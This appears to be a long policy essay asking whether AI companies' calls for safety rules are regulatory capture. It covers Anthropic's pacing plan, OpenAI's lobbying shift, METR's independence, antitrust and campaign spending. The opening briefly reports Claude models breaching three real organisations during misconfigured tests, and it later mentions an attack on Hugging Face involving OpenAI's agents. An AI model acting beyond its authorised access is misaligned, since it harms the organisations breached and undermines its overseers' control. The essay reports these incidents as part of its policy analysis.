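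Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later backed away from the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company that wanted only to frighten lawmakers would have had little reason to play down its own incident. Anthropic seems instead to cite danger when arguing for general rules and to be less eager to discuss it when the fault is its own.

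These incidents happened at the leading companies, so they are strong evidence for watching those companies closely but much weaker evidence for restricting developers of less capable models.

### Can the leaders slow down alone?

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would eventually seek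 an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Sacks replied the next day, 13 September, in a post reprinted by Townhall (2026). "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman. He said that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should do so, and he would support them. They did not need anyone's permission, or evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". If they made their own regulatory framework a condition of slowing down, he would take that as proof of another attempt at capture.

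The standard reply is that a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to somebody less careful. Google's releases gave this reply some force, because they showed that the two leaders did not have the frontier to themselves for long, if they ever had. Google issued four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and claimed first place for the last of them on one ranking of coding ability.

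Anthropic nevertheless did some of what Sacks had asked. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that the company used the time to improve security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend the delay if the work was not done by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

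A leading company can slow down by six weeks without a law, so Sacks was right about short delays. But it probably could not slow down by a year without losing its lead, and Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety research. Sacks's argument doesn't show how a company could sustain a delay that long.

#### The waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. This would give people time to study the model before it influenced its successors. The rule is more intrusive than the June proposal because it restricts what a company does with a model before anyone outside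 can buy it.

If each new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most four such rounds a year, however fast the work became. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. That wait is far too short if safety requires at least 60 days. Amodei said that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic might lengthen its own.

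Jeremy Howard had attacked this part of Anthropic's conduct in June, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. He thought that a laboratory that really wanted to slow self-improvement would stop using its best model for frontier research and let everybody else use it, and he complained that Anthropic was doing the reverse. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself, so he was testing the company's consistency. The 14-day wait is a small step toward what he described.

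The waiting period would be a poor way to shut out competitors, because it would hold back the company with the best model the most, and a rival whose model doesn't count as frontier could keep working. The greater risk is in how the wait is administered. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend it. An agency that did so for one company and not for another could decide who leads the industry. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold this power.

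### Would pacing be a cartel?

Sacks also told the two companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". If car makers agreed to release new models less often, each would save on research and sell its old designs for longer, and buyers would be worse off. An agreement among AI developers to improve their models more slowly would have the same effects, whatever its purpose.

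Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver. Amodei's wording was softer, at least in the line quoted by Townhall. He said it would be helpful for the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions".

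Antitrust law could make it difficult for AI companies to agree privately to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered the case of an engineers' society that forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. AI companies that made a pact to slow down could expect the same answer. The law firm Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

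In the same post, Sacks urged the two companies to settle the matter by agreeing with each other not to build superintelligence. Because they are competitors, such an agreement would expose them to the legal risk he accused them of inventing.

Four plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in California, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, citing Politico. They allege that the support of the companies' leaders for coordination amounts to an illegal agreement to slow AI down. Nick Rowley, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, fears that private, self-interested deals could let AI escape human control, and he wants the government to set the rules openly.

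Rowley's distinction matters more than the word "cartel". Companies can generally lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust law. A speed limit that Congress debates and a court can review is still open to capture, but the public can see and change it. If the companies set the limit privately, with a promise of immunity, outsiders could not easily tell a safety measure from an agreement to protect profits.

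### Would testing replace lawsuits?

Sacks suspected that the companies wanted an approval process that "supersedes product liability", so that a developer with a government certificate could not be sued for damage its model caused. Townhall pointed out that the September essay did not mention liability. The suspicion was reasonable, because Philip Morris had hoped for similar protection from tobacco regulation.

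Amodei responded in November, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies". He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, although an Anthropic draft bill that had leaked earlier would have overridden significant parts of state law.

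He rejected the opposite view, that liability alone is enough. Lawsuits give a company a reason to be careful, as Sacks says. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

### Is METR independent?

The evaluator Amodei named was METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and investigates their failures. Sacks told Amodei to stop pretending that METR was independent "when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Sacks did not name any investor, employee or payment in his post.

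Some of METR's ties to AI companies are documented. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was among the first members of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. METR became a separate organisation at the end of 2023, and Christiano left the trust in 2024. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. That statement doesn't cover the companies' shareholders, so it neither confirms nor refutes what Sacks said about investors.

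Townhall connects two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, to groups that publicised the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, and to a scholarship Coxon once held. But it documents no payment from either man to METR. It also says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large investment round, while Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the lead investor.

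METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published what it found about OpenAI's agents. According to Mowshowitz, it has also questioned the method of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. The Straits Times reported that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding was alarming, but it also supported Amodei's case for a speed limit, so it doesn't show that METR would publish something that hurt Anthropic.

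METR's dependence on access may be a bigger problem than its friendships. Mowshowitz says the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator that wants to see more therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that controls its access. However, embedded evaluation does not have to be done by METR. Amodei's June proposal would have let the government authorise and inspect several evaluators, and Sacks's complaint is a good reason to prefer that to letting a company pick its own.

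### A company with shares to sell

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November at $83 each. Shareholders would value a rule that kept competitors away, and critics had seen a motive in the listing before it happened. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the September essay was a marketing ploy, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word. Warning that a product is becoming dangerously powerful also implies that it is very good. Townhall adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had never made an annual profit, and that a barrier built and staffed by taxpayers would be their cheapest available advantage.

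But shareholders also want revenue soon. Within weeks of selling them stock, Anthropic announced that its next model would be late, that new frontier releases were on hold, and that it wanted a law to slow its own research. That would have been a considerable risk for a company interested only in its share price. The shares had dipped below $83 the week before, and they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have expected the rules to protect Anthropic, or they may have thought six weeks didn't matter, and one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

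Sacks offered a third possibility, that caution is "simply good business" after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because customers want models that behave predictably. He is probably partly right. If so, the company's interests and the public's coincide for now, and the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if they diverged.

Anthropic's earlier conduct doesn't settle the matter. Mowshowitz reports an exchange in which Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and disputing publicly with the Department of Defense. His critic, Nathan Calvin, listed other choices, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the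 risks were under control. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate insincerity to judge that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". He may well be right, but sincerity doesn't rule out capture, since AT&T's engineers were probably sincere too.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want stricter rules than Anthropic does. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the effects of AI, called the November essay a step in the right direction. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such a deal. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and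 undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and that the world would lose the technology's benefits.

Amodei's plan would slow his own company's business, unlike the law that Yandle's bootleggers wanted, and this counts in his favour. But the plan would not stop that business, and a company that depends on selling frontier models has an obvious reason to prefer slower development to a pause.

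## Does the AI companies' lobbying record fit the accusation?

David Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening lawmakers into rules that would protect it from competitors. If leading AI companies wanted strict rules, they would probably have supported the strict bills that lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and Washington have proposed since 2024. Until 2026 most of the large companies opposed these bills or asked Congress to override them, and Anthropic was the main exception.

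### Who supported which bill?

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also covers frontier model safety.

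In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills about the people who inspect AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and requires them to be independent.

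| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Urged a different approach | Supported | Trade groups opposed | Lobbied against | Critical |
| Federal moratorium (2025) | Wanted relief from state laws | Opposed | Lobbied for | Lobbied for | Supported |
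| RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed final version | Criticised early version, welcomed final one | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed | Opposed |
| SB 315 (2026) | Praised | – | – | – | – |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Supported | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that the company's position is unclear, not that it was neutral.

SB 1047 is the best test of the accusation because it was the strictest of these bills. OpenAI and Google opposed it even though they sold access to closed models and could easily have paid for the audits, which would have been a heavier cost for a company trying to catch up. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, which is less surprising. Meta published its models' weights and might have been held responsible for harm done with versions that other people had modified. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on models with published weights. Yew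 and Judge report that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill.

Anthropic asked legislators to narrow SB 1047, and they dropped a proposed state agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that wanted the highest possible barrier to entry would not have asked for a lower one. But the changes also brought the bill closer to Anthropic's existing practices, and SB 53 later matched them more closely.

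In New York, OpenAI and Anthropic praised an AI safety law after it was weakened. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul, whom the industry had lobbied, agreed to sign it only if legislators cut the maximum to $3 million and rewrote much of the text to resemble SB 53. The companies' praise could reflect support for a safety law or relief that it was no longer strict.

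Google and Meta took their clearest position on the moratorium. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that their lobbyists, along with Amazon's and Microsoft's, were urging senators to pass it. The same month, Amodei argued in the New York Times that the moratorium was too blunt because it would remove state laws without replacing them with a federal law.

### OpenAI changes its mind

OpenAI has moved further than any other company in the table. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, arguing that they should not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Wei and colleagues observe that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

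By 2025 OpenAI was openly asking for less state regulation. In March its head of global affairs wrote to the White House proposing that developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state laws (Lehane, 2025). In August, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a "patchwork" of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". It asked him to imagine the space race with California's aerospace industry tangled in such rules.

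A year later the tone was very different. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which said the world needed more than voluntary commitments and company policies. In July *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for moving the country towards a common baseline. On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, it wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting for the most advanced systems. In the same statement, OpenAI said that if it could not meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of its models' capabilities, safety should come first.

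OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, and admitted that it had previously declined to endorse some of them. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* says it had lobbied against some of them. Six days later, the company backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement that outsiders assess developers' work.

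Critics close to the White House say such rules would protect the leading companies' dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs, according to NDTV. OpenAI's proposal fits this charge poorly, since it would bind only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and would not restrict open models. For many customers, open models are the cheapest substitute for OpenAI's own, so a company trying to shut out competitors would be more likely to target open models. However, a policy statement commits OpenAI to little, and legislators could draft the thresholds differently. Supporting SB 813 also committed it to little, because that law doesn't require anyone to have an audit.

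OpenAI's position began to change before the attack on Hugging Face in July, so embarrassment over the attack cannot be the whole reason. OpenAI cited a recent jump in its models' capabilities. State laws also help to explain the change. California and New York had enacted theirs by June, so OpenAI was no longer choosing between regulation and none, and one federal law might be easier to follow than several state laws. OpenAI promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted, which leaves open what it will want afterwards.

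### Money on both sides

Companies and their leaders have also funded opposing sides in election campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of political committees founded in August 2025, wants light federal rules and opposes rules that differ between states. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, founded a few months later to counter it, favours stricter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. That condition has limited effect if the gift frees other donors' money for elections.

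The table compares the two sides. CNBC calculated the figures to 20 October from federal filings, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The final totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Groups for stricter rules, mainly Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional primaries | about $26 million | $32.1 million |
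| General election, to 20 October | about $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total reported after the election | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The totals are larger than the sums above them partly because they include the last two weeks of the campaign. Leading the Future also spent on state races, and Public First's total is self-reported. The table excludes the separate committees Meta set up in 2025 for state elections.

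Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a higher number, more than $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors. This includes gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors. It also combines money given to oppose regulation with money given to support it, so it doesn't show how much went to either side.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, lost by 39% to 35%. According to UA.News, Leading the Future spent $8.3 million against him and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the industry's campaign aims to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Bores's defeat fits that description, but money alone doesn't explain it, because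 his side spent nearly twice as much.

The victory cost Leading the Future a large donation. Brockman had given it $25 million and planned to give as much again, but he withdrew the second gift after OpenAI's employees objected. The network then avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, which also makes Leading the Future's 41 winners less impressive. Some of them don't support its agenda. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

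The winning candidates backed by Public First include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and whose laws apply to Anthropic as well as its competitors. But money spent for or against stricter rules can affect policy without producing a law. NDTV Profit points out that blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one, since a bill needs both houses and must avoid a presidential veto. This gives the side that wants no law an advantage when both sides spend the same amount.

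### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group, to ask experts how AI companies were influencing American policy. They promised anonymity to the experts, who came from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organisations. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and remedies officials consider. They named direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

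Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The other thought that developers had no reason to defend a market before they had learned to make money in it. That second reason is weaker now that AI companies sell their products widely. Another interviewee suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more.

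Most interviewees did not think American policy was already captured. But the group was small and chosen partly through the researchers' contacts, and nobody in it worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The researchers also showed each interviewee a list of methods of influence before asking which mattered, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews ended before the fights over SB 1047 and the moratorium.

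Birhane and colleagues studied news reports instead. They drew 25 articles at random from 100 about regulation or capture that experts had collected. To select another 75, they searched Google News for coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, which returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, filtered the headlines for terms such as "regulat", "antitrust" and the names of large companies, and sampled 75 of the 181 articles that still seemed relevant.

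They found 249 instances of mechanisms that enable capture. These included lobbying, as well as breaking or misreading existing laws on privacy, copyright and competition. Eleven of the Reuters articles contained none. Forty-nine of the 100 articles contained a justification for the industry's position. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

How the articles were selected made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. So the 249 instances cannot show how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure that. The labels were also uncertain, since the two readers of each article often disagreed at first. The list of 27 mechanisms has no separate entry for a company that seeks strict rules to hurt its competitors, which makes that kind of capture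 harder to detect. The Reuters articles end in March 2025, before SB 53 became law and before either election network existed.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial public comments that people and organisations had sent to ten federal agencies about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators. It does not cover private meetings, where Wei's interviewees thought much of the influence lay.

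### Safety work as a substitute for law

A company can also use safety to avoid a law. Yew and Judge, who criticize voluntary standards for alignment research as well as testing, describe the argument for such standards as a kind of loop. In their account, a developer promises to add safeguards if tests show a dangerous capability, and it describes the tests as rigorous, which makes the promise seem dependable. When a lawmaker proposes to require such safeguards, the developer says that the science of testing is too immature for a law and that governments should help improve it. Research by universities and public institutes then gives the voluntary system more credibility.

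Yew and Judge cite Anthropic's response to SB 1047 as one example. Amodei wrote that the youth of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". From alignment research, they cite Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having one AI system judge another's answers against written principles. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that the method "ensures" that the AI follows its rules, which suggests that no person needs to check. Yew and Judge fear that a company that automates safety in this way makes it harder to say who is responsible for a failure.

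This evidence is mainly public statements, and it does not show whether they changed any legislator's vote. A developer can also hold both views honestly, because a test may be good enough to warn engineers about a model but too crude for a court to use in deciding whether the developer broke the law.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, worries about a related tactic. Congress can override state laws under the American constitution, so a company facing strict rules in California might ask for a federal law and get a weak one that cancels the state's. The company could then truthfully say it had supported regulation. The tobacco industry's 1965 bargain over warning labels worked much the same way. Overriding state law can also have a legitimate purpose, because fifty different sets of rules could be a real burden, especially for small firms. Congress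 could avoid the problem by setting a minimum that states may exceed, as Amodei now proposes for most areas.

#### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond certain danger levels without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a version under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

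This supports part of Yew and Judge's argument. In 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to rely more on companies' own safety plans, and two years later it weakened the best-known promise in its own plan. Anyone who had delayed a law because of that promise would have been left with neither the law nor the original promise. But Anthropic did not use its plan to resist all regulation. Five months before weakening the promise, it supported SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such plans and follow them.

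SB 53 could not have kept the promise in force, though, because it lets a developer change its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore holds a company only to its latest promise. It lacked a minimum standard of its own, which SB 1047 had come closer to setting.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

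Less than three weeks before signing the accord, OpenAI had said that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Its signature does not prove that it had changed its mind again, because the president opposed binding rules and offered only a voluntary agreement. Anthropic was still asking for a federal law in November. The accord looks more like a substitute for law that the government could use to answer public alarm without going to Congress.

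Voluntary commitments can also lead to binding rules. Seven companies made promises about testing and security to the Biden administration in July 2023, and an executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A good test of the new accord will be whether its signatories cite it as a reason to reject or weaken the FRONTIER Act.

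### Which companies, and when?

The accusation that leading developers seek strict rules fits OpenAI in May 2023, when Altman called for licensing, and again from June 2026. It fits Anthropic from 2025 onwards, when the company supported SB 53, paid for political advocacy and proposed government testing of frontier models. Both companies asked for regulation, but the record doesn't show the public harm that would make this capture. SB 53 imposes modest duties on a few large developers, including those that supported it, and Congress hasn't passed the stricter proposals.

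OpenAI from 2024 to 2025, Google and Meta in the fight over the moratorium, and Andreessen Horowitz throughout sought weak rules or none. They mostly argued that regulation would hurt innovation and competition with China, and that differing state laws would be costly. If the public needed the rules they defeated, that could be capture in the wider sense, but their arguments did not usually depend on a safety claim.

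Yew and Judge's account fits OpenAI's comments to the government in 2023 and its request for relief from state laws in March 2025. It also fits Anthropic's position on SB 1047 before the amendments. In these cases the companies most clearly used safety work to argue against binding rules, and in none of them did they ask for a strict law. Google and Meta have said much less in public about the 2026 bills, so their signatures on the accord are weak evidence of what they want now.

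## How can genuine oversight be told from capture?

Leading AI companies have asked for rules that might favour them, and some of those rules might also protect the public. Deciding whether such a rule is capture therefore requires a standard of proof. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets one that even some famous accusations of capture do not meet.

### What an accuser has to prove

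Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture. First, the accuser must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. Second, they must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, they must provide evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

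The first requirement is hard to meet. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls capture a "much-abused" idea and sees an obvious problem in defining it by the public interest. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using as the standard the aims of a statute that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Anyone can then compare an agency's decisions with the law it is meant to carry out. But this method can't detect capture of the law itself, because an agency could faithfully apply a statute that a company had written to suit itself. Congress has yet to pass the main rules for frontier AI, so anyone alleging capture has to say what a good law would achieve and defend that view.

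A company's profit from a regulation meets none of the three requirements. Stigler disagreed, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) adds that a policy may match an industry's wishes because the industry and the public want the same thing.

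This seems to have happened in American radio. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new ones, and scholars came to treat the decision as a classic case of capture. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, reports that Moss and Jonathan Decker returned to the historical record and found no evidence that the stations had put improper pressure on the commission. They found that every major group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the decision as a way to keep costs down and reception good.

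Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new trunk airlines out for forty years, comes closest to meeting their standard for capture. Even there, they call proof that the airlines deliberately caused the board's policy "elusive". They accept that so strict a standard will miss some real capture, but they consider false accusations the more common mistake at present. A company that keeps no written record of its motives would benefit from their caution.

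They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes the rule worse, but it still does more good than harm. In the invented case of the gas heaters, suppose that preventing the poisonings is worth $100 million a year and that a sound standard would cost $40 million. If requiring the patented valve adds $30 million to the cost, the public still gains $30 million, so the capture is weak and the government should keep the standard but allow a cheaper sensor. If the valve adds $70 million, the public loses $10 million a year and the capture is strong.

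Capture can be weak even when a company has a lot of influence, since the company might write every word of a rule that still does more good than harm. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare. They also think corrosive capture, their term for an industry getting rules weakened, is now probably more common than the kind Stigler described. Repealing a rule that an industry has already weakened would only weaken regulation further, so the remedy for strong corrosive capture is a better rule.

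### Does the sponsor have to mean it?

Calling a safety argument a disguise implies that its sponsor doesn't believe it. Carpenter and Moss likewise find capture only if firms "actively and knowingly" push policy away from the public interest. Wei and colleagues require only that the industry's influence produced a harmful outcome. AT&T's ban on competitors' telephones cost its customers the same whether or not the company believed the telephones were dangerous. Its engineers probably did believe it, so the ban might count as capture only under Wei and colleagues' definition.

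Regulators can come to see the world as an industry does, and sincerely believe they are serving the public when they advance its agenda. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if firms set out to shape the regulators' thinking for their own benefit. In AI, some evaluators once worked for the companies they now assess, and they may share those companies' assumptions even if nobody planned it.

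Intent matters when people decide whom to blame or punish, and how far to trust a sponsor's next proposal. Philip Morris's internal files, for example, are a good reason to be suspicious of anything else it proposes. Intent matters much less in deciding whether a rule should stand. The Supreme Court judged North Carolina's dental board by its membership and supervision, which are also far easier to establish than anyone's motives.

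### Six questions about a safety rule

An outsider can learn a good deal from a rule's text, the evidence behind it and the institutions that will apply it. Court rulings, treaties and economic research provide several ways to examine all three.

In 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington considered air pollution limits for cement plants. It ruled that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. The same principle can be applied to a company's warnings: **can outsiders check the evidence of danger?**

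*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, checked an unpublished MIT study which suggested that chatbots could help people without scientific training to cause a pandemic. The paper found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. The check covered early chatbots, so it shows little about later models. Openness can also be a misleading sign, because the most serious evidence may be the most dangerous to publish. Someone who insisted on full publication would dismiss a well-founded warning about a pathogen because its evidence was secret, yet accept a weak warning about spam. Independent reviewers with security clearances can examine secret evidence, but the public then has to trust the reviewers.

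**Does the rule impose a real cost on its sponsor?** The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a costly act reveals something about a person only if it would cost an insincere person more. A sponsor's willingness to accept the cost of a rule is therefore weak evidence of good faith if a company that only wanted to hurt its rivals would accept it too. Salop and Scheffman's work on raising rivals' costs shows that such a company often would.

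The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member to give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, competence, funding and staff, and to separate it from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Under the Supreme Court's ruling on the dentists, it also matters who sits on a board and who supervises it. Together they suggest a third question: **is the approving body independent in its funding, staff and appointments?** But an independent regulator can lack knowledge of the industry. According to Moss and Carpenter, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that regulators of a very complex industry need specialised information from the companies. The regulators' decisions may then seem to favour industry even when they are pursuing the public interest, and the result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

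**Is there a less restrictive alternative?** In 1951 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Madison, Wisconsin, that forbade the sale of pasteurised milk unless it had been processed within five miles of the city's central square. Madison said it needed to inspect the plants. The Court replied that the city could send inspectors to distant plants and charge the plants for the visits, or accept milk that met equally high standards under a federal rating system. The city's own health commissioner had testified that the second option would protect consumers adequately. A critic can nearly always imagine a slightly gentler rule, as Justice Harry Blackmun warned in 1979, so the alternative has to be one that would work with the inspectors and money the government has.

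A fifth question is, **can people appeal, and do the powers expire?** American law uses both appeals and expiry dates to correct bad decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, under which agencies close unless the legislature renews them. But appeals are worth most to companies that can afford years of litigation, and such companies may use them to delay a rule the public needs. Expiry dates can fail to end a power, as with the Iran emergency, which presidents keep renewing. They can also remove needed protections. In July 2023 the security rules for about 3,200 high-risk chemical facilities lapsed because Congress did not renew them in time.

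The last question adapts an idea from antitrust law. In 1898 William Howard Taft, then a judge, held that an agreement limiting competition could be lawful only if it served a larger legitimate purpose and went no further than that purpose required. The question for a safety rule is **whether its sponsor would accept it without the part that favours the sponsor**. The Chicago meatpackers in effect would not, since they accepted inspection only if taxpayers paid for it. But public funding also made the inspectors more independent, so there can be a good reason to refuse.

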